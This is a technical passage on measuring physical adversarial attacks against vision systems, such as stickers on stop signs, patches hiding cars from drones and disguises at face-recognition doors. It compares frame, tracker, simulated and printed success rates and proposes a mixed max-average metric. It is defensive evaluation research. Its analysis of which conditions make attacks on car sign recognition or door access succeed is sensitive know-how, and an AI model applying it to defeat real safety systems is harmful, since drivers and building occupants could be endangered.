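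If frames were independent, an attack that succeeded in 90% of them would have a $0.9^{60}$ chance, or about 0.2%, of succeeding in every frame of a given run of 60. At a per-frame rate of 98%, the chance would be 30%. The 2019 study concludes that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate of over 98%, because 59 out of 60 is 98.3%. Under independence, a rate of 98.3% would give a 36% chance of succeeding in all 60 frames, and a 95% chance would need a rate of about 99.9%.

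In real video, a detector's failures tend to cluster, so an attack can make a tracker lose an object at a much lower success rate than if the failures were spread evenly. For example, a tracker drops a sign if a sticker hides it in the last 60 of 100 frames, but keeps the sign if the 60 hidden frames are spread evenly through the clip. To predict the tracker's behaviour, a tester therefore has to record the results in frame order.

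An attacker can also target the tracker. The 2019 study's method removes the object's true box for a few frames and creates a false one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the object and calculates that the object is moving that way. When the attack stops, the real object is too far from its predicted position for the tracker to match the two. On 20 driving clips, this succeeded nearly every time with three attacked frames, whereas hiding the object for fewer than 60 frames worked at most about 25% of the time. The attack was tested only on digitally edited video, not with printed patterns, but the result shows that a low share of fooled frames doesn't necessarily mean an attack has failed.

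### From missed frames to missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They filmed printed signs from 45 to 4 metres away and calculated the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges, using at least 400 frames per range. A simulated car with a tracker, a route planner and a controller then approached the sign at 25 to 35 mph, and the simulator deleted detections at random to match the measured rates. Five combinations of attack and detector, with average frame success rates of 5.2% to 71.2%, caused no violations in ten runs at each speed.

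The 71.2% figure shows why attack gain matters. The detector in that test, YOLOv2, never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the nine ranges, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack gain was only about five percentage points.

The attacks caused no violations mainly because of the distances at which they succeeded. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, another detector, YOLOv3, still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had already registered the sign before the car had to brake. Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks for the distances that affect braking, and sampled sign sizes as often as an approaching car would see them. The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. One redesigned attack had a frame success rate of 62.3%, lower than the 71.2% above,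 yet it caused violations in all ten runs at 35 mph. It targeted a different detector, but the comparison shows how poorly the frame average predicts what the car does.

The zero-violation results are less general than they appear. Zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. When the researchers varied the tracker and braking settings for one attack at 35 mph, the original version of the attack caused violations in an average of 18% of runs. The simulator also deleted each detection independently within a distance range, whereas real misses tend to be consecutive. This probably made the long gaps that cause a tracker to drop a sign less likely in simulation.

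### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's system on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They recreated three published hiding attacks, which they call RP2, SIB and FTE, and designed each on two publicly available detectors because they had no access to the cars' own software. RP2 is the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and FTE is the attack Jia and colleagues had used against a 2021 car. They tested 30 combinations, counting stop signs and 25 mph signs separately, and ran each three times.

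All four cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. Two of the 30 attack combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the average in the original papers was 51.6% for attacks on models other than those the attacks were designed for. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, and FTE fooled none of the four cars.

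Three runs give little information about any single combination, since three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, for safety, on the roof of a car park. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with a little over two seconds at 30 mph, so a hiding attack has far more time to fail. The attacks might therefore do better at road speeds. The comparison was with bare signs, so it doesn't show whether the two successes needed an optimised pattern or only something covering the sign.

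Wang, Xie and colleagues found one likely reason for the low rate. They showed a sign to each of four stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. To fool a car with this kind of memory, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign, which is every-condition success across frames. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, which is any-condition success.

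To estimate the effect of this memory, they divide the approach into $n$ segments with frame success rates $f_1, \dots, f_n$. If the detector can first see the sign at distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$, and it needs time $t$ to register a sign, then it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The estimated success rates are

$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{creating} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{d/(nvt)}$$

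With two segments, one chance in each, and success rates of 0% and 100%, the frame average is 50%. The hiding rate is 0% and the creating rate is 100%. For the three published hiding attacks, tested on the detectors they were designed for and averaged over several speeds and values of $t$, the results were:

| Attack | Average over frames | Estimated rate of hiding the sign from the car |
|---|---|---|
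| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

These estimates depend heavily on $t$, and the experiments show only that $t$ is at most about a second. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a hiding rate of about 15% if the car takes one second to register a sign and about 2% if it takes half a second.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that the segments are independent. With one chance in each five-metre segment, SIB's product is 39%. Without that assumption, the probability of succeeding in every segment could be anywhere from 22% to 57%, depending on whether the same approaches fail in several segments. Even the upper bound is well below the frame average of 87.1%.

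The frame average can also rank a hiding attack and a creating attack in the wrong order. SIB has a version of each, and the hiding version had the higher frame average. But after allowing for the car's memory, the estimated success rate was 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for creating one.

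## How well simulated measures predict success on printed objects

Road tests are slow and expensive, so many published success rates come from simulation. *DARTS* (2018), an early study of attacks on traffic-sign classifiers, transformed its adversarial images digitally because printing and testing every design cost too much. It reported the share of images to which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label as "simulated physical attack success". This is an expected success rate over a distribution of transformations, used in place of a measurement on real objects.

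Simulated results can be right in one respect and wrong in another. They get the *level* right if the simulated and physical success rates are close, the *ranking* right if the attack with the higher simulated score also does better in print, and the *location* right if the object works under the same conditions in simulation and in print. For example, a simulator that adds 20 percentage points to every attack's success rate ranks the attacks correctly but gets every level wrong.

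Conversely, a simulator can get the summary measures right but the individual bins wrong, which is harder to notice. With equally weighted bins, a simulator that predicted sticker B's five success rates in reverse order would give exactly the right average, minimum, maximum and quantiles. A defender who relied on it would guard the two bins where the sticker almost never works.

### The operational envelope

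Yuan and Zhang ran the most detailed test of location. Their system, AdvScene, reconstructs a real scene from photographs taken from many sides. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. The tester chooses one view, called the anchor, and designs a patch for it with an ordinary attack method. AdvScene then fixes the patch to the object's surface inside the reconstruction, so that it shrinks and foreshortens as the virtual camera moves.

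The system's output is the patch's *operational envelope*, the region of conditions in which the fixed patch succeeds:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta : S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here $\theta$ is one condition and $\Theta$ is the set of all conditions considered. The expected success rate is the total probability of the conditions inside the envelope. Any-condition success is 1 if the envelope contains at least one condition, and every-condition success is 1 only if it contains every condition in $\Theta$. A tester can calculate all three measures from the envelope and the probabilities, but can't recover the envelope from the measures alone.

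Nobody can measure the whole region, because a condition in AdvScene has nine adjustable settings. Three describe where the camera points, three describe its position relative to the object, and three describe the lens and framing. Yuan and Zhang's large-scale tests used 91 values of each setting, with three noisy versions of each value, which makes 2,457 views per scene. They varied one setting at a time, so these views lie along nine lines through the anchor and leave most combinations untested. A patch that works at a long distance and at a steep angle may still fail when the two are combined.

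### Seven scenes in print and in simulation

Yuan and Zhang tested their system against real photographs of seven scenes, each containing one object. The objects were three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a binder, an envelope, a book and a laptop. They designed a targeted patch for each object, printed it, attached it and photographed the scene from many positions, taking an average of about 305 images per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same place. They used a single classifier, a Vision Transformer, both to design the patches and to score all the images.

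They also tested a simpler simulator, which warps the flat patch to suit each view and pastes it onto a render of the clean scene. This overlay resembles the image transformations that EOT commonly uses. To compare a simulator with the photographs in a bin $B$, they define *consistency* as

$$\text{cons}(B) = 1 - \big|R_{\text{sim}}(B) - R_{\text{phys}}(B)\big|$$

where $R_{\text{sim}}$ and $R_{\text{phys}}$ are the simulated and physical success rates. Over all the photographs, the overlay's consistency was 93.54% and AdvScene's was 99.30%.

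Even a poor predictor can get a consistency score as high as these. The physical success rate was 45.26%, so a program that guessed each photograph's outcome by coin toss would be expected to score about 95%, more than the overlay. Consistency compares only totals, so it would be 100% even if a patch succeeded in half of the photographs and the simulator predicted success in exactly the other half. When camera positions are matched, a stricter check is to count how often the simulated and physical outcomes agree for the same photograph.

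The success rates by bin are much more informative than the totals.

| Distance | Angle | Physical | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
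| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All photographs | | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

In close, steep views, the printed patch almost never worked, but the overlay predicted success about 60% of the time. Yuan and Zhang attribute the gap to the overlay keeping the patch's appearance from the front, which a real patch on a surface loses at a steep angle. AdvScene predicted no successes in these views.

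One success in about 526 photographs would give a rate of 0.19%, so this bin probably held about a quarter of the roughly 2,135 photographs. If so, it added nearly 15 percentage points to the overlay's overall success rate. The overall error was only 6.5 points because the overlay underestimated success in six of the other seven bins.

### How each summary performs on the same data

Averages, extremes and quantiles can all be computed from these eight bins, and they give different impressions of the two simulators.

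| Summary | Physical | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate over all photographs | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |
| Unweighted mean of the bins | 39.3% | 42.1% | 43.2% |
| Rate reached in at least 75% of bins | 24.7% | 44.5% | 34.8% |
| Lowest bin | 0.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest bin | 66.9% | 59.9% | 63.7% |
| Physical rate in the simulator's highest bin | – | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Mean size of the error per bin | – | 19.0 points | 6.3 points |

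The overlay's typical error in a single bin is three times as large as AdvScene's. The unweighted mean is misleading here because it favors the overlay, with an error of 2.8 points against AdvScene's 3.9. Guessing 50% for every bin would have given a mean error of 20.7 points per bin, hardly worse than the overlay's. The rank correlation between simulated and physical success rates across the bins, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, is 0.86 for AdvScene and 0.07 for the overlay.

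The overlay's maximum predicts the level fairly well, at only seven points too low, but it comes from the bin where the real patch almost never works. This is to be expected, because taking a maximum tends to select the bins where the simulator overestimates success most. The only two bins that the overlay overestimated are its two highest. ViewFool's search had a milder version of the same problem. An average can still get the level right by luck, because overestimates and underestimates cancel.

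This can mislead anyone who searches in simulation and then photographs only the most promising conditions. A tester guided by the overlay would have photographed close, steep views, seen almost no successes, and might have concluded that the patches were harmless. But the patches worked two times in three at steep angles from a little further away. AdvScene didn't find the best bin either, but the bin it ranked first had a physical success rate of 60.7%, about six points below the best.

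Both simulators predict the quantile in the table poorly. However, quantiles over eight bins are unstable, and a different one would have shown much closer agreement. For example, the success rate reached in at least half of the bins is 49.0% in the photographs, 50.0% for the overlay and 53.4% for AdvScene.

### AdvScene beyond three metres

Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimated physical success by 17.5 points in one bin and 14.6 in the other, making both predictions about 70% too high. The overlay underestimated physical success, but its mean error was smaller, at 11.4 points against AdvScene's 16.0. Yuan and Zhang suggest that distant objects cover so few pixels that small errors in the reconstruction or the estimated camera position matter more. They treat these results as a calibration and draw their main conclusions only from near and medium distances.

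The overall consistency of 99.30% does not reflect this weakness because few of the photographs were taken from so far away. The overlay's rate averaged 51.72% over these bins but was at most 59.85% in any bin and at most 13.89% beyond 3 metres, so fewer than 18% of the photographs can have come from beyond 3 metres. The mix of distances would be very different for a driver, since the simulated car in the stop-sign tests needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph.

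The table combines results from seven patches on seven objects, so it doesn't show the range of distances and angles at which any single patch works. Between 1 and 3 metres the patches worked best at the steepest angles, but below 1 metre they almost never worked at those angles. Differences between bins may be partly due to differences between the objects, such as a binder and a stop sign.

Yuan and Zhang then used AdvScene on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. In the driving scenes the envelopes were lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side and moving the camera one way makes the sign more oblique. The envelopes for attacks meant to make the sign disappear also differed between two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Both results are plausible, but the seven-scene check involved only targeted attacks on one classifier, so it doesn't establish how accurate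 AdvScene is for disappearance attacks on detectors. It also doesn't test whether AdvScene ranks competing attacks correctly.

### Rankings that changed in print

In the first physical study, Kurakin and colleagues found that three methods of altering images ranked in the opposite order once the images were printed and photographed. Each method could change any colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The "fast" method takes one large step that raises the classifier's error. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps, and the "least-likely class" method takes many small steps towards the label that the classifier considered least probable. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images, scored first as files and then as photographs of printouts.

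| Method | Altered images misclassified as files | Altered images misclassified in photographs | Unaltered images misclassified in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 63.7% | 63.6% | 20.2% |
| Basic iterative | 71.6% | 51.0% | 27.1% |
| Least-likely class | 99.0% | 40.0% | 28.9% |

The least-likely class method was the strongest on the computer but the weakest in print. Subtracting the errors on unaltered images makes the contrast larger, with an attack gain of 43 points for the fast method and 11 for the least-likely class method.

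Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether the digitally strongest images survive printing and photographing better. They selected images that the classifier labelled correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it, with at least 80% confidence in the wrong label. They measured the *destruction rate*, the share of digitally successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after printing and photographing. For the fast method, selection lowered this rate from 12.5% to 5.1%. For the basic iterative method, selection raised it from 40.4% to 60.0%. The rate rose for both iterative methods at all four alteration strengths they tried.

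The most extreme case was the least-likely class method with changes of at most 2. Every selected image fooled the classifier as a digital file, but in the photographs the classifier labelled 93.1% of the altered images correctly, about the same share as for the unaltered ones (92.2%). Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often reach high confidence through subtle adjustments that printing and photography destroy. They did not design the alterations to survive the camera, so these results are a reason to distrust scores on untransformed digital images, but not averages over well-chosen transformations.

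A more recent reversal involves attacks that did allow for changes of size, rotation and colour. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, designed two kinds of patch to hide cars from an overhead camera, one placed on the roof and the other on the ground around the car. They measured how far each patch reduced the detector's *objectness*, its score for whether a box contains an object. The physical figures here are for two stationary cars in sunlight.

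| Patch position | Digital reduction | Physical, grey car | Physical, white car |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 71.2% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Around the car | 81.4% | 57.1% | 25.2% |

The digital figure was nearly right for the roof patch but far too optimistic for the patch on the ground, so the ranking reversed in the physical test. The two figures are calculated slightly differently, since the digital one averages the reductions for individual cars and the physical one compares average scores with and without the patch. The test used only two cars in one street, so it shows that digital rankings can be wrong but not how often they are.

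Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran a similar digital experiment and again found a larger reduction for patches around the car, 85.5% against 72.6% for patches on the roof. Their physical results have the same values as those in the 2021 study, which they cite, so the two papers report only one physical test. Woo and Lee suggest that a patch on the ground depends on its exact position relative to the car, so placement errors, occlusion and changes of viewpoint interfere with it, while a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible.

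Their digital results also include a second score, mean average precision, which correctly predicted that the roof patch would do better in the physical test. Lower values mean a stronger attack, and the score fell to 5.98% with the roof patch and 7.46% with the patch around the car. The roof patch was ahead in all four combinations of training and test conditions for which they compared the two, but only by 0.2 to 2.5 points, so the agreement with the physical test may be luck. Still, a digital ranking can depend on the score used, even when the patches and images are the same.

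Researchers tend to print only the designs that did best in simulation, so physical tests can also miss cases where a design that did worse in simulation would do better once printed. Du and colleagues found that simulating snow, rain and fog during design made their patches less effective in digital tests, so they printed only patches designed without weather. It remains unknown whether the patches designed for weather would have done better outdoors.

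### Designing against the hardest transformations

In a study by Miao and colleagues, changing the design objective had a similar effect in simulation and in print. They attacked classifiers that recognise objects from point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface) instead of from photographs. They compared EOT with their own method, maxima over transformation (MaxOT), which searches for several of the most damaging transformations and optimises the shape against those. The search uses a statistical model to choose promising starting points, because random ones often lead to less damaging transformations.

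For a classifier called PointNet, they then printed 50 shapes designed with each method on a 3D printer and scanned them.

| Design method | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| EOT | 76.20% | 72.36% |
| MaxOT | 82.50% | 80.12% |
| Difference | 6.30 points | 7.76 points |

The simulation overestimated the physical success rates by only two to four points, and MaxOT had the higher rate in both settings. But the number of physical trials is unclear. If each of the 50 shapes had been scanned and scored once, both rates would be multiples of 2%, which they aren't. With 50 independent trials per method, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 points, so MaxOT's physical gain could easily be due to chance. Matching the shapes between the two methods might reduce that margin, and repeated scans of the same print would reduce it only if their outcomes varied.

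The experiment also tests a design objective, not a reporting measure. It suggests that an attacker who prepares for the hardest transformations may succeed more often overall on real objects, much as the digital min-max study found a higher rate of success on all versions of an image at once. To learn whether a simulated worst case predicts physical success better than a simulated average, one would have to calculate both for the same shapes and compare each with the physical result. A scanner also avoids much of the variation in lighting and distance that affects a camera.

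### Lost effect between the file and the print

Much more of the effect was lost in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025), which tested patches on a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, using one attack on each of two detectors. Average detection confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with the same patch printed. The printed patches lowered confidence less than a quarter as much as the digital ones, even with an industrial printer and the camera only half a metre away.

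Results for individual objects are less predictable than the averages imply. Against YOLOv3, the digital patches reduced confidence by more than 0.5 for both the cup (from 0.97 to 0.24) and the plant (from 0.81 to 0.25). With printed patches, the cup's score was 0.58, but the plant's was 0.87, higher than with no patch. The cup accounts for this detector's entire average drop in print, since the other four objects had the same average confidence with a printed patch as without one.

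Biton and colleagues attribute the gap between simulated and printed results to colour errors in printing and changes in the scene. On average, 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. Much of that difference may not come from printing, because 78.26% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. Their remedy is to skip the simulation and design the patch in place, using a projector to display each version on the object and a camera to record the result.

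*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), by contrast, reports that its patches kept high success rates after printing and in real scenes. At the other extreme, the printed aerial decals never hid a vehicle within the simulated altitude range, although 21 pairs of photographs were too few to rule out the success rate found in simulation. The size of the loss from simulation to print seems to depend on the attack, the object and the test, so a tester can't correct a simulated rate by subtracting a standard amount.

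Simulation can overestimate some kinds of failure and underestimate others. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) tested driving models in a simulator and in a physical environment. In the physical environment, adversarial attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary corruptions of the camera image caused failures more often. The paper attributes the first result to clean, artificial images having more predictable pixel values, which makes them easier to attack. A simulator that overstates the success of attacks may therefore also understate the failures that happen without an attack, and attack gain depends on both.

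### What larger simulation benchmarks can check

A benchmark of thousands of simulated images avoids the problem of small samples, but it may still be unrealistic. For *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) took 14,651 traffic signs from real street photographs. For each sign, they worked out how a patch should be positioned, tilted and lit, so that a program could insert any design into the photograph. They compared this with a simpler synthetic test, in which a program pastes a standard drawing of a sign at a random place on a background and rotates it by up to 15 degrees.

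The comparison covered three patch sizes and six detectors, three of which were adversarially trained. The table gives the success rates for the smallest patch, a 10-inch square.

| Detector | Synthetic signs | Signs in street photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% |
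| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The synthetic test overestimated success in all 18 combinations of detector and patch size, by 13 to 61 points and an average of 36. Lighting explains part of the overestimate. When Hingun and colleagues removed the lighting adjustment from their benchmark, success rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Geometry mattered less than lighting in their tests, whereas in Yuan and Zhang's photographs a flat overlay failed badly at steep angles. The two results are compatible if most of the street photographs show the signs roughly head-on.

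Hingun and colleagues conclude that success in synthetic tests doesn't predict success on their more realistic images. They are clearly right about the level of success, but whether synthetic tests predict rankings depends on what is being ranked. Their plots of different kinds of sign show no clear relationship between the two scores, but the rank correlation across the 18 combinations of detector and patch size is about 0.91. Larger patches and undefended detectors give higher success in both tests, and those differences are large enough to appear even in a crude simulation.

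Detectors with similar attack success rates on synthetic signs can still differ widely in street photographs, which can mislead a defender. The adversarially trained YOLOF looks as vulnerable to the small patch as the ordinary Faster R-CNN on synthetic signs, but in the street photographs the attack succeeds only a third as often against YOLOF as against Faster R-CNN. With the largest patches, the synthetic rate is above 96% for five of the six detectors, but their rates in the street photographs range from 53.6% to 86.1%.

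*REAP* is itself a simulation, so this experiment tests whether results from a simple simulator predict those from a better one. For the physical check, Hingun and colleagues used 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, to measure how accurately the program reproduced the patch's corners and colours. They did not use the photographs to test whether the detector made the same mistakes on real and simulated patches, which it might not, because a render can look nearly right but lose the fine details that make a patch work.

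*PADetBench* is a wider comparison, testing 23 attacks against 48 detectors in a driving simulator. Every attack on a given type of object is tested in the same weather and at the same distances and viewing angles, with 7,200 images per attack in the main test, so the benchmark is well suited to ranking attacks within the simulator. Its success rates differ from those in the original papers, which *PADetBench* attributes to newer detectors and more demanding conditions. Because the detectors, conditions and attack tests all changed together, it is unclear from the difference which set of figures is closer to reality. Finding out would require printing a sample of the attacks and photographing them under conditions that match the simulated ones.

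### The missing comparison of measures

A literature search found no study that calculates average, worst-case and quantile measures for many simulated attacks and then correlates each with physical success. The available evidence therefore can't establish which of the three predicts best. The AdvScene bins allow a comparison of summary measures, but only for one small group of patches. Most of the reversals in print concern average scores reported without worst-case or quantile scores.

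A useful study would first have to choose which physical outcome to predict. A simulated average may best predict the share of passing cars that misread a sign, while a simulated maximum may best predict whether an attacker can find a position that works every time. Comparing all three measures with the physical average alone would unfairly favor the simulated average.

A study of how well a simulated measure predicts physical success would also need many printed designs. If the correlation between the two were 0.5 across 30 designs, the 95% interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.73, which is too wide to separate a good predictor from a poor one. With 100 designs, the interval would narrow to about 0.34 to 0.63.

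Taking too few photographs of each design would weaken every correlation. Suppose the designs' true physical success rates average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the tester took 20 independent photographs of each design, even a measure perfectly correlated with the true rates would have an expected correlation of only about 0.89 with the measured rates. With 100 photographs of each, this would rise to about 0.97, but testing 100 designs would then require 10,000 photographs.

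## When the attacker chooses the conditions

An average over photographed or simulated conditions treats them as if nobody had picked them. In a real attack, somebody decides where the sticker goes and when, and that person wants it to work. The case for judging a defence by any-condition success, the maximum over the whole family of conditions, rests on four premises:

1. The attacker controls the conditions.
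2. The attacker knows which conditions work.
3. The defender cannot exclude those conditions.
4. One success is enough.

If all four hold, the attacker brings about a condition in which the attack works, however rarely that condition would occur by chance. Whether they hold depends on the setting. Three useful test cases are a sticker on a road sign, a disguise worn in front of a face-recognition camera at a door, and a roof pattern meant to hide a vehicle from a drone.

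### Control of the conditions

The attacker has the most control at a building's door, where they choose how far from the camera to stand, how to hold their head and when to arrive, although the building's owner controls the camera and most of the light. On the road, the attacker picks the sign and the street, but drivers choose their speed, their lane and when they pass. Yuan and Zhang describe such conditions as "not fully controlled by the adversary at test time". An attacker hiding a vehicle from a drone decides little except where to park, because the drone's operator picks the altitude, the angle and the hour.

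The attacker's control over the conditions also depends on their goal. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask whether the attacker chooses the starting point or receives it by chance. An attacker who wants any self-driving car to run any stop sign can use the most favourable sign in the city, but one who wants a crash at a particular intersection has to accept the sign and the lighting there.

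No attacker in these settings controls everything, so the maximum over all conditions overstates what any of them can do. But an attacker can control more than a defender expects. A sticker that stays up for a month will be exposed to many kinds of light without further effort from the attacker. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses sound to blur the picture in the victim's camera, a condition most testers would have left to chance.

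### Knowledge of what works

Security researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. An attacker who knows how a detector works still has to find out which street corner to use, but can often buy the equipment to do so. *DARTS* points out that an attacker could buy or rent the type of car they want to attack, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain the same model of camera as the target's.

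*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) objects that most published attacks skip this reconnaissance, although every attack needs it and defenders can often see it. Its main example is an attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. One version required the attacker to know roughly 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests.

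This objection is weak for road signs, because a car maker is unlikely to notice a rented car driving past a sticker on private land. It is stronger at the door, where each failed attempt happens in front of the defender's camera unless the attacker has bought an identical reader to practise on. It is strongest for the drone, because the vehicle's owner normally can't see whether the detector found the vehicle and has to rely on tests against some other detector.

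### Conditions the defender can exclude

The owner of the door can install steady lighting, mark a place to stand, post a guard and limit the number of attempts. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2020), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies fingerprint and face readers, sets a limit of five attempts. If a disguise worked in 10% of independent attempts, an attacker would have a 41% chance of getting in within five attempts, and would almost certainly get in if attempts were unlimited.

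A drone operator can fly a second pass from another altitude. A car maker can't exclude low sun or wet roads, but it can stop relying on the camera alone, for instance by checking signs against a map.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues think researchers ignore most of these options because they test the model in isolation. All 31 defences against such attacks in a widely used IBM toolbox either modify the model or filter its inputs. The criticism is fair, but a tester should remove a condition from the family only after checking that the whole system does not act in that condition. Gilmer and colleagues consider a guard who is supposed to compare each visitor with the matching photograph but doesn't bother, and so adds little protection against impersonation.

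Defenders can also make conditions unpredictable. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may depend on a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract it. They also consider it legitimate for a defence to make a new random choice each time it is used. If a door system picks one of several lighting patterns at random for each attempt, an attacker who knows the patterns still can't choose which one is used.

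### When one success is enough

At the door, one success is usually enough, because the attacker is then inside. On the road, one success is enough to create a false sign but not to hide a real one, because many cars store any sign they have detected. Wang, Xie and colleagues calculate how much the outcomes can differ for two attacks with the same frame success rate. If each attack has a 50% chance of success at each of five moments, the hiding attack works about 3% of the time and the creating attack about 97%.

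The gap between hiding and creating stop signs persists when SIB, the published attack that comes in both versions, is used on detectors it was not designed for. Its estimated success rate, averaged over six such detectors, was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for creating one. Any-condition success is therefore a reasonable measure for attacks that create false signs, but a poor one for attacks that hide real signs.

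For the drone, everything depends on the number of passes, because the roof pattern has to hide the vehicle on every one of them.

The four premises come closest to all being true for an attack on an unattended door whose reader the attacker can buy. They are least convincing for a vehicle that drones fly over repeatedly. Most road attacks fall between these cases: the attacker chooses some of the conditions, and the rest are left to chance.

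### Maximising over choice and averaging over chance

Partial control calls for a measure that treats the two kinds of condition differently. Let $a$ stand for the *attacker-chosen conditions*, such as the site, and $n$ for the *chance conditions*, such as the weather when a car arrives. For a fixed object, the *mixed measure* is

$$M = \max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{n}\big[S(a, n)\big]$$

For each choice $a$ open to the attacker, the tester averages success over the conditions $n$ left to chance, then takes the highest average. The distribution of $n$ can depend on $a$, since the attacker's choice of street, for example, affects the traffic.

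The mixed measure always lies between the overall average and the full maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a,n}\big[S(a,n)\big] \;\le\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_n\big[S(a,n)\big] \;\le\; \max_{a,n} S(a,n)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the best of several averages can't be lower than their weighted mean. The right-hand one holds because an average can't exceed the largest value it includes. The mixed measure equals the average if the attacker chooses none of the conditions, and the maximum if the attacker chooses all of them.

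In an invented example, an attacker has one sticker and two possible sites.

| | Day | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Site 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Day and night are equally likely. If both sites are equally likely too, the overall average is 0.55. An attacker who can choose the site but not the time picks site 2 and gets 0.60. An attacker who can choose both picks site 1 by day and gets 0.90. (The maximum over single photographs would almost certainly be 1.)

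Choosing the time helps the attacker more here than choosing the site, because an attacker who could choose only the time would get 0.75. The best site also depends on whether the attacker can choose the time. A defender who looked for the highest number in the table would guard site 1, but an attacker who can't choose the time would choose site 2.

An attacker who could choose the site after seeing whether it was day or night would use site 1 by day and site 2 by night, for an average of 0.75. A printed sticker left in place doesn't allow this, but a disguise that someone puts on at the last minute might.

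An attacker who can't choose the conditions can partly make up for it by waiting. Suppose one car passes by day and another by night, their outcomes are independent, and the attacker needs to fool only one of them. The chance of at least one success is 0.91 at site 1 ($1 - 0.1 \times 0.9$) and 0.84 at site 2 ($1 - 0.4 \times 0.4$), so the attacker now prefers site 1 even without choosing the time. When the attacker's goal spans more than one frame or car, the score $S$ should therefore describe the whole goal, such as "at least one car misreads the sign this week".

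The mixed measure also reflects partial defences, which the full maximum doesn't. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) criticises worst-case accuracy as biased against defences "that are partially effective around all points". If a new detector cut the sticker's success rate to 0.2 at both sites by day and night, the mixed measure would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, but the maximum over many photographs would still be 1.

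FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), which is used to certify biometric readers, divides fake fingerprints and faces into "species" of attack. The acceptance rate of the most successful species is a worst case over species and an average over attempts. This suits an attacker who can choose what kind of fake to make but can't fully control how the reader responds to each attempt. An average over species would suit an attacker who chose a species at random.

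### Selection error

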